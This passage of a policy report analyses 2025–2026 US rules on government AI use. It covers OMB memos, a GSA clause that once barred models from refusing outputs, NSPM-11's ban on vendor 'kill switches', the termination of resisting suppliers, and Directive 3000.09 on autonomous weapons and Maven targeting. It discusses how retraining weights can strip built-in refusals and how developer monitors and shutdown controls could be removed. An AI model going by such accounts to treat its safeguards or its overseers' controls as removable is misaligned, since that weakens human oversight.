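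The department's border agency then uses the model to rank job applicants. Hiring is on OMB's list too, so the same duties apply. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis uses the same software to rank its own applicants. Hiring is routine business, so this is probably not a national security system, but the practices are voluntary for this office because it belongs to the intelligence community. If the office also runs the model on a classified network to look for links between people on a watchlist, OMB's rules do not apply at all.

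The hardest case is when the intelligence office passes a threat score to an immigration officer. The applicant sees an ordinary immigration decision, but the AI that produced the score was part of a national security system. The immigration service could follow OMB's rules for all its own software even if no one had tested that model under them. The Justice Department has a similar division within the FBI, whose intelligence branches belong to the intelligence community while agents on an ordinary fraud case do not.

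Some commenters on the 2023 draft of M-24-10 objected that the national security exclusion was too broad. OMB responded in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) and kept the exclusion. M-24-10 pointed to the national security memorandum then in preparation (NSM-25), and when the White House released the Framework that October, it said that every federal use of AI would fall under either M-24-10 or the Framework. M-25-21 dropped that link. It refers to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, but not to NSM-25, which was still in force. NSPM-11 has since instructed officials to align national security policy with M-25-21.

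### Judging whether agencies comply

M-25-21 shows what agencies were required to do by April 3, 2026, but not whether they complied. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concluded in 2026 that the memo's flexible approach, which has each agency build its own compliance structure, makes consistent implementation harder. That conclusion concerns the design of the rules, not how many systems met the deadline.

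Readers could answer part of the question from the records that agencies must publish. A low number of waivers might mean that agencies had done the required work, or that officials had decided their systems were not high-impact or had classed them as pilots. Agencies must publish a summary when they decide that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact, but they need only keep an internal record of pilots. The Pentagon's 2024 statement that it had no waivers under M-24-10 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

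Agencies also write their own inventories, so even a complete inventory cannot show that a test was adequate. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office would have to compare the entries with the underlying test results and check whether agencies had switched off the systems that failed.

### What OMB asks of developers

OMB issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), on the same day as M-25-21. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts that agencies extend after that date. It excludes national security systems and all purchases by the intelligence community. Contracts for high-impact uses must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. Vendors must either give agencies the time and access to test a system on data the vendor cannot see, or run the tests themselves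 under close agency monitoring. Vendors may not train commercially available models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent.

These terms give developers some protection because the contract repeats duties that would otherwise appear only in an OMB memorandum. But they don't give developers the right to see an agency's impact assessment or to object to a waiver. M-25-22 also does not settle what happens when a use is lawful but the developer's own policy forbids it.

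OMB came closer to that issue in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. When they invite bids for a language model, they must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses. They may also ask what kinds of output the model's safety filters restrict. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation of either principle, the agency can end the contract for default.

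M-26-04 treats the acceptable use policy as information for the buyer and does not tell agencies to override it. The duty of neutrality could still put pressure on a model's refusals if an official sees a refusal as the developer's ideological judgment. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. M-26-04 exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

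### The "any lawful purpose" clause for civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the government, went much further in a draft clause on March 6, 2026. By then the Pentagon had already ordered similar language added to its own contracts. GSA's clause required contractors to give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It also barred a system from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's or AI provider's "discretionary policies". That would have applied to some safeguards built into the software as well as to the terms of use.

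The clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even if it had bought access to the model under standard online terms it could not negotiate.

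After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft on June 17. It removed the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new license covered only commercially available features, and only for the purposes defined in the contract. This left a developer much more room to keep its own limits on a civilian contract.

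The revised draft was stricter on neutrality, requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model was unbiased where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. GSA could run unannounced tests with benchmarks it did not have to disclose beforehand, and a contractor that failed to comply could have to pay part of the cost of removing the system. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause trouble for models with built-in moderation or safety policies, and advised contractors to keep records of relevant government queries that a model declined. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

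GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from its procurement regulations before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave October 19 as the effective date and reported that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. For contracts that include the clause, the October wording determines how much a developer can refuse, and formal rulemaking could change that wording again.

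## What replaced the 2024 memorandum in June 2026?

NSM-25 came with a companion document, the 2024 Framework, that listed forbidden and high-impact uses of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, has no such companion. It consists mostly of instructions for buying, testing, sharing and staffing AI, with one short passage on what agencies may not do with AI and two clauses that restrict AI suppliers. It also rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That almost certainly includes the Framework, which was the main guidance issued with NSM-25, though the text does not name it.

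The rescission took effect immediately, but the policy meant to govern AI in national security systems was not due for another 90 days. Until then, neither OMB's rules nor the Framework covered AI in those systems. The Constitution, surveillance statutes, Directive 3000.09 and agencies' own policies still applied, though some of those policies, such as the intelligence community's directive on AI, now referred to rescinded documents. Agency heads must align such policies with NSPM-11 only after the new guidance comes out.

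NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. The Framework covered only AI that was part of a national security system. NSPM-11 has no such limit, so on a plain reading its few bans also cover ordinary office software at the Pentagon.

### The four pillars

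Under the adoption pillar, agencies must find missions where AI would help and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". They must also make frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". The memorandum does not define an unnecessary barrier, so in practice the official running the program will often decide what counts as one. A six-week test of face recognition software might be considered an unnecessary barrier, or it might be considered the kind of rigorous check that the assurance pillar calls for.

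The adaptation pillar favors commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, agencies may customize a model or build their own, and they should share the result with other agencies where possible. This weakens built-in refusals, the one developer safeguard that works without the customer's cooperation, because an agency that holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can retrain the model to remove them.

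For assurance, AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. A steerable system's internal behavior can be shaped toward a set of objectives, and a controllable system can be monitored and corrected. All four properties describe how well a system serves the people operating it, so a program that compiles files on peaceful protesters could have all four.

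Systems must also operate in line with law, government policy and guidance, a list that omits the developer's own policy. Testing must cover security and functionality, including whether a system is available when needed and works with other systems. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the Framework's requirement that agencies check whether a model was less accurate for some demographic groups.

The accountability pillar bars the national security enterprise from developing or using American AI for censorship, for building in an ideological slant, or for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The censorship ban is broader than the Framework's, which applied only to "unlawfully" suppressing speech. But NSPM-11 does not define censorship or ideological bias, so officials have a lot of room to interpret both.

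The surveillance ban adds less, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and the word "unauthorized" mainly stops staff from acting without approval. Neither word blocks a lawful program that a senior official has approved. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum promises that the government will not use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people", but omits the word "unauthorized".

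### Reliance on the chain of command

NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for meeting these obligations "at every level of command". One advantage over a committee is that a named commander can face discipline for an unlawful order and cannot blame a vendor or a review board. However, the commander who wants to use a system is often also the one who must judge whether the use is acceptable.

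The Framework had involved other people in that decision, though all of them worked for the government. A chief AI officer approved waivers, a privacy officer reported on them, and a governance board received test results. The White House's 2024 rules also required agencies to update whistleblower protections so that staff using AI for military or intelligence work could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety. The public text of NSPM-11 assigns none of these tasks. It defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions, attacks and data loss, but doesn't use the term anywhere else.

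Congress could investigate misuse from outside the chain of command, but a later order makes it harder for lawmakers to get information from companies. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reported. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege. The order also covers subcontractors. A developer that learned of a troubling use of its model might therefore have to consult the customer before answering a congressional committee's questions about it.

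### No power to disable a fielded system

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes this as "no 'kill switches'".

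The memorandum's wording leaves some doubt about which actions government approval would permit. The words about knowledge and approval come straight after "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. If so, a company could not keep a shutdown switch even with the government's consent. The fact sheet applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well, which would let an agency and a developer agree in advance on how to shut down a model that turned out to be dangerous.

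The clause forbids a company from having the capability, even if it would never use it. How much this affects a developer depends on how it delivers its model. Anthropic has no control over an installed copy of Claude Gov, so that arrangement would probably comply. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access, and one whose monitor blocks prompts in real time can prevent particular uses. Both would probably have to give the government control over those functions. Conditional deference depends on developers keeping these controls. A developer could still ask for a monitor that only records usage, though, because recording doesn't disable anything.

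It is less clear how the clause applies to refusals that come from training. A model that declines a request has in some sense prevented a use, but the company trained it before delivery, and the agency had a chance to test the model and reject it. The D.C. Circuit's concern about restrictions built into Claude suggests that the government could argue either side.

Suppose a developer discovers, after delivery, that its model misreads map coordinates in certain documents. It can warn the agency and offer a corrected version, but it can't install the correction or withdraw the model without approval. Commanders have good reason to want this requirement, since software that changes or disappears without notice during an operation could get people killed. But it also leaves the agency to decide whether to keep using a model that the developer considers unsafe.

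### Ending contracts with companies that resist

The termination clause enforces these policies. As far as the law permits, the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems "shall" end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The clause also covers subcontractors, which matters because AI developers often supply the Pentagon through another firm, as Anthropic did through Palantir.

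The official can end a contract for default or for convenience. A termination for default means the company failed to perform, and the company may then have to pay for a replacement and may struggle to win later contracts. In a termination for convenience, the government no longer wants the contract and normally pays for work already done. A company that kept every promise in its contract would have a good argument against a default termination, but a much weaker one against a termination for convenience.

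The clause is mandatory, but the official who must end the contract also decides whether a pattern exists. NSPM-11 does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, provides no hearing, and sets no deadline for terminations, although Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists terminations among the tasks due within 90 days.

Lawyers and analysts, including Crowell & Moring, read the clause as aimed at companies that try to limit government use. The introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations article linked it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That is probably the intent, but the text is less definite. The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in NSPM-11, and a usage limit that the government accepted in a signed contract is not obviously a "capability to prevent use". A developer could argue that the clause covers technical control over fielded systems, not negotiated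 limits. An agency could answer that continuing to demand such limits obstructs rapid adoption.

The clause refers to all four pillars, so it could also apply to conduct unrelated to usage limits. If officials decided that a model's refusals reflected ideological bias, they could cite repeated refusals as a pattern.

Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year when they need a supplier for national security. The permitted reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing, within 30 days, to the president's national security adviser and science adviser. NSPM-11 neither provides for renewal nor rules it out. An agency that relies heavily on one company's model could use a waiver to give itself time to find a replacement.

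### Comparison with the 2024 Framework

The table compares the Framework with the public text of NSPM-11. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered could fill some of the gaps.

| | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Named prohibitions | Nine, most of them conditional | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact list | Seven kinds of activity, plus a general definition | None |
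| Minimum practices | Impact assessment, bias checks, operator training, human oversight and monitoring, among others | No list; the governance policy should follow OMB's M-25-21 where appropriate |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a minimum practice for up to a year, renewable | Let an agency keep a supplier for up to a year despite the termination clause |
| Reporting | Annual inventory and prompt waiver reports to the White House; public waiver totals | Supplier waivers go to two White House advisers; the governance policy must add reporting requirements |
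| Testing | In realistic conditions before a high-impact use, with independent review where practicable | Security and functionality testing for AI that agencies adopt; standard methods due within 120 days |

A Framework waiver let an agency drop a safeguard that protected people affected by AI, while an NSPM-11 waiver lets an agency keep doing business with a company that has resisted government policy.

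The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the Framework's rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. The government may still require one, since nuclear command has its own policies and the classified annex could address the subject. But a developer could no longer cite the Framework as a presidential rule against removing the human.

In the earlier example, an agency wants to follow a man through an airport with face recognition. If NSPM-11 were the only rule, the agency would have to make sure that the surveillance was lawful and authorized and that the software was secure and reliable. It could skip the Framework's bias check without a waiver, because NSPM-11 does not require that check. If the agency had picked the man only for his political speeches, a lawyer could no longer cite an outright ban and would have to show that the Constitution or another law forbade the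 tracking.

### What was due by September and October

NSPM-11 set two main deadlines. By September 3, 2026, 90 days after signing, officials had to produce:

- an update to Directive 3000.09, with a review every year afterward;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including implementation and reporting requirements;
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues;
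- a roadmap for access to advanced computing, which should include high-security facilities and a test range for national security AI.

By October 3, 120 days after signing, they had to:

- revise procurement so that agencies could quickly bring in the newest models from several vendors;
- develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including against distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs;
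- start exchanges of data and models between agencies;
- begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on;
- develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff;
- write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices;
- submit standard testing methods to the White House for review.

Of these, the governance policy matters most to a developer deciding whether to defer to government rules. OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems were to write it together. The committee dates from 1990 and handles the security of national security information, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a separate memorandum re-establishing the committee as part of a cybersecurity policy (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity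 Policy*). The committee's background is therefore in protecting systems from attack, so much of the expertise on bias or wrongful watchlisting may have to come from elsewhere.

NSPM-11 directs the drafters to "maximize consistency" with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If they followed M-25-21 closely, impact assessments, testing before use and a high-impact category would return in some form. The Framework's bans would not return, because M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. The drafters could also decide that civilian rules on public inventories or appeals were not appropriate for classified work.

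Apart from the weapons directive, it is unclear which of these documents officials finished on time. A news search for the governance policy finds only articles from June, before it was due. This is weak evidence that officials missed the deadlines, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the governance policy or the roadmap, the annex is secret by design, and the testing methods need White House review before any release. A company negotiating a contract would have to ask its customer which documents exist and whether its own staff may read them.

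### Speed with assurance, or protections removed

The administration presented NSPM-11 as a way to give troops better AI without lowering standards. Its fact sheet described NSM-25 as "an outdated document" that imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors, but gave no examples. It also noted that in May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so it evidently had not prevented a wider choice of suppliers.

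Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, offered a more careful defense. He argued that the government depends on models it did not design and cannot easily replace, and that NSPM-11 therefore requires both speed and safeguards. The government offers companies large contracts and help with security. In return, it demands control over deployed systems, and it keeps several rival companies available in case one refuses. As he reads the memorandum, an acceptable system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

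He also contrasted Biden's voluntary testing through a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. The contrast holds for companies that submitted models for testing before release, but it is weaker for agencies' own uses, because NSM-25 already left those evaluations to the agencies. NSPM-11 adds a demand for common testing methods and a shared test range, and the range depends on funding from Congress.

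Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has called on Congress to strengthen AI provisions in the annual defense bill, also welcomed the memorandum. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the focus on technical talent, secure computing, testing and updated guidance on autonomous weapons, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. These are mostly things that would help the government understand what it buys, and an agency without skilled testers can't carry out even a well-written safety rule.

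The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to the loss of the Framework. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. The memorandum's text supports this criticism, because it requires agencies to respect civil liberties but rescinds the document that contained the concrete steps for doing so.

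EPIC also objected to the phrase "privacy and civil liberties of American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional and privacy protections. A presidential memorandum cannot take away rights granted by the Constitution or a statute, and another part of the same pillar refers to constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. In practice, however, officials may check more carefully for harm to citizens than for harm to permanent residents with the same rights.

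Small Wars Journal, which covers military affairs, took a position between these views. Its staff called the accountability pillar one of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy, but pointed out that NSPM-11 creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce it. That praise seems generous, since the Framework's list was more specific. The staff also noted that the memorandum treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates", so an agency might deploy a system while officials were still writing the standards for it.

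Nguyen and EPIC mostly judge NSPM-11 by different risks. Assurance protects the government from models that fail and vendors that interfere. The Framework's checks were also meant to protect people an agency might wrongly watch, detain or refuse entry. Better testing will catch software that confuses two travelers, but it won't stop an agency from accurately tracking someone without good reason.

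### The September 2026 order and accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new name does not change NSPM-11's scope, because the memorandum uses a statutory definition of AI, which an executive order cannot amend. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Later rules that used this definition instead of the statutory one could cover more or fewer systems.

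The same day, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia signed a separate one-page accord. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it says companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

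The accord concerns developers' own controls and could improve them if companies follow it. On a classified network, though, a developer can monitor deployment only if the customer allows it, and NSPM-11 does not require agencies to allow it. None of the accord's reported terms limits what a government agency may do with a model, restores the Framework's bans or changes the supplier clauses. The accord also did not end the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which the D.C. Circuit had upheld four days before the company's chief executive signed.

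## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 Framework but left in place Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on weapons that choose their targets. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, rewrote it in January 2023, and has kept it under presidents of both parties. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites it. A developer that dropped its own limit on autonomous weapons would probably rely on this directive more than on any other government rule.

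The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing for a wide range of weapons and also requires senior officials to approve a smaller group of them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A system counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

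With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target and the machine may do nearly everything else. It can search for possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the missile. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous. Crews must use them in a way that makes the missile's sensor likely to detect only the chosen target.

For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the operator has to choose a specific target or group of targets, not just a type of target. A drone sent to attack five tanks on a certain road is semi-autonomous, but one sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because it selects which ones to hit.

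| System | Do the directive's basic rules apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts any tank of one model within a set area | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Missile fired at a tank that an operator picked | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Yes | No |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Yes | No |
| Software that recommends buildings to strike, if it is not part of a weapon | No | No |
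| Cyberweapon that chooses its own targets | No | No |

The directive also excludes mines and unarmed drones.

The original definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revision's new design and review requirements but objected to several changed definitions and terms.

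### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon that the directive covers must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called the term flexible because the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which quotes that paper, explains that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

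A commander might meet this standard by studying the valley, finding no civilians there, and releasing the drone to hunt tanks for two hours without anyone approving each strike.

Pentagon officials do not always describe the policy this way. One told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive reflects this. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". The official may have described current practice accurately, but the Pentagon could change that practice without amending the directive.

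People have long been confused about what the directive allows. A former official from the office that rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

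### Testing

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must look for unexpected behavior. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the weapon is changed after the first round of operational testing, it must be tested again to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

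The directive sets no maximum error rate. According to its glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Some of the requirements would be hard to meet with a frontier model. Designers must provide appropriate technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain, but customers rarely see a frontier model's training data. Testers must also confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. The Pentagon could reprogram the model itself if it held the weights, but otherwise it would have to wait for the developer to train a new version.

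In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that officials said AI weapons and other Pentagon projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for target recognition. The finding is relevant to Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. However, the finding does not show that any weapon skipped its tests.

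### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

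In the first review, officials check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have shown that operators can use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war, someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.

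An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. A drone approved to hunt tanks in the desert would probably need new approval to hunt trucks in a city.

Four kinds of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
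- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a sentry gun that selects people as targets would need senior review even if it only defended a base. The Department of Defense's 2012 text similarly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from its defensive exemption. The 2023 text added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

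The organization building a weapon makes the first judgment about whether the weapon needs senior review. It can consult a Pentagon working group but does not have to. But the directive tells the acquisition office to make programs document any decision that a weapon is exempt, so an inspector can check it later. Early prototypes need no approval, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or a similar milestone. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, although using a prototype in real operations does.

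The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any one of the reviewing officials. The directive does not define urgent need, require written findings or limit how long a waiver lasts. Waivers under the 2024 Framework, by contrast, expired after a year unless the chief AI officer renewed them. A waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not lift the testing rules or the requirement to design for human judgment. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

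Little is publicly known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and in 2023 the outlet still could not establish whether any had. Perhaps no program met the criteria, or officials waived the review for those that did. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but it goes to the defense committees rather than to the public. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons or was developing them.

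### Software that recommends targets

The directive does much less to regulate decision-support software, which analyzes intelligence and proposes targets for a person to approve. Its text can be read in two ways, but it does not require senior review of this software under either reading.

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it applies to the software only if the software is part of one. If the Pentagon treats the software and the missile as one system, the directive's testing and judgment requirements apply. The combined system is still only semi-autonomous, because the definition of that term allows software to find possible targets and show them to an operator who chooses.

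Suppose an analyst's software flags a building as a barracks and gives it a high priority. An officer approves the target, and a pilot bombs it. The officer may have spent an hour checking old photographs, records of visits and recent satellite images, or ten seconds reading the software's label. The directive puts the system in the same category either way, because a person selected the target.

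The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons made more sense when such a weapon was typically a missile and the operator could see the tank it was aimed at. An officer working through a long list of buildings recommended as targets often has only the data used to compile the list, and may not know how old that data is.

### Maven and the strike in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most prominent software of this kind in US military use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes it as built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

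The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams could work at once and may have prepared their targets long before the war.

One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS reported that it was a girls' school and that the US military had labeled it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek describes press accounts that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

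Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His answer is consistent with the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuits that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models.

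The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public does not know whether Maven recommended the school, ranked it, or only displayed a target that people had entered years earlier. It also does not know who checked the entry, what the ignored warnings were, or whether anyone could have told from the screen that the data was old. The strike may have been a familiar kind of intelligence failure that would have happened without AI, or software may have moved a bad entry through the system faster than people could catch it.

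The gap in the directive exists in both cases. If an officer approved the target, as Amodei's account of the process implies, the strike did not require a weapon that had been through senior review. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's procedures for checking targets still applied. They were supposed to protect the school, and Directive 3000.09 added little to them.

The 2024 Framework was also still in force during the strike. Its general definition of a high-impact use may well have covered target recommendations. If it did, the Pentagon would have had to assess data quality and train operators not to trust the software too readily, unless it waived those requirements. No public record shows whether it took these steps for Maven or issued a waiver.

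### Proposals for a new definition

In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the revised directive treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They argue that this follows the directive's logic, which already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

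Bondar and Mande's main example is Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's Delta software combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors and coordinates the units that use them. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to run the whole process from detection to attack. A review that examined only the drone would then miss the part of the system that decided what to hit. They still want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in combat.

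Their definition would not clearly cover Maven as the Pentagon describes its process, because software that waits for an officer's approval does not engage targets without human intervention. Elsewhere they write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That much broader scope could include software that only makes recommendations, and it would create a lot of work for reviewers, since a substantial change to an algorithm requires two new approvals. If officials revised the software every few weeks, they would need a quicker process for small changes or would probably depend on waivers.

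Tan (2026) proposes a narrower change in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security. He would tighten the existing definitions and keep the overall structure. One problem he raises is that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous when only doctrine prevents them from acting fully autonomously.

The directive exempts weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A drone with software that lets it select targets itself can therefore avoid review if its instructions tell crews always to choose the target. Commanders may not use the drone autonomously without approval, but a unit that has lost its radio link to the drone would have a strong reason to try. If the directive defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, the drone would need review before any unit faced that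 choice.

Tan's approach would be easier to carry out and addresses weapons that exist now, while the CSIS approach prepares for software that will launch attacks by itself. Neither definition would do much about an officer who approves a bad recommendation, because both still depend on whether a person makes the selection.

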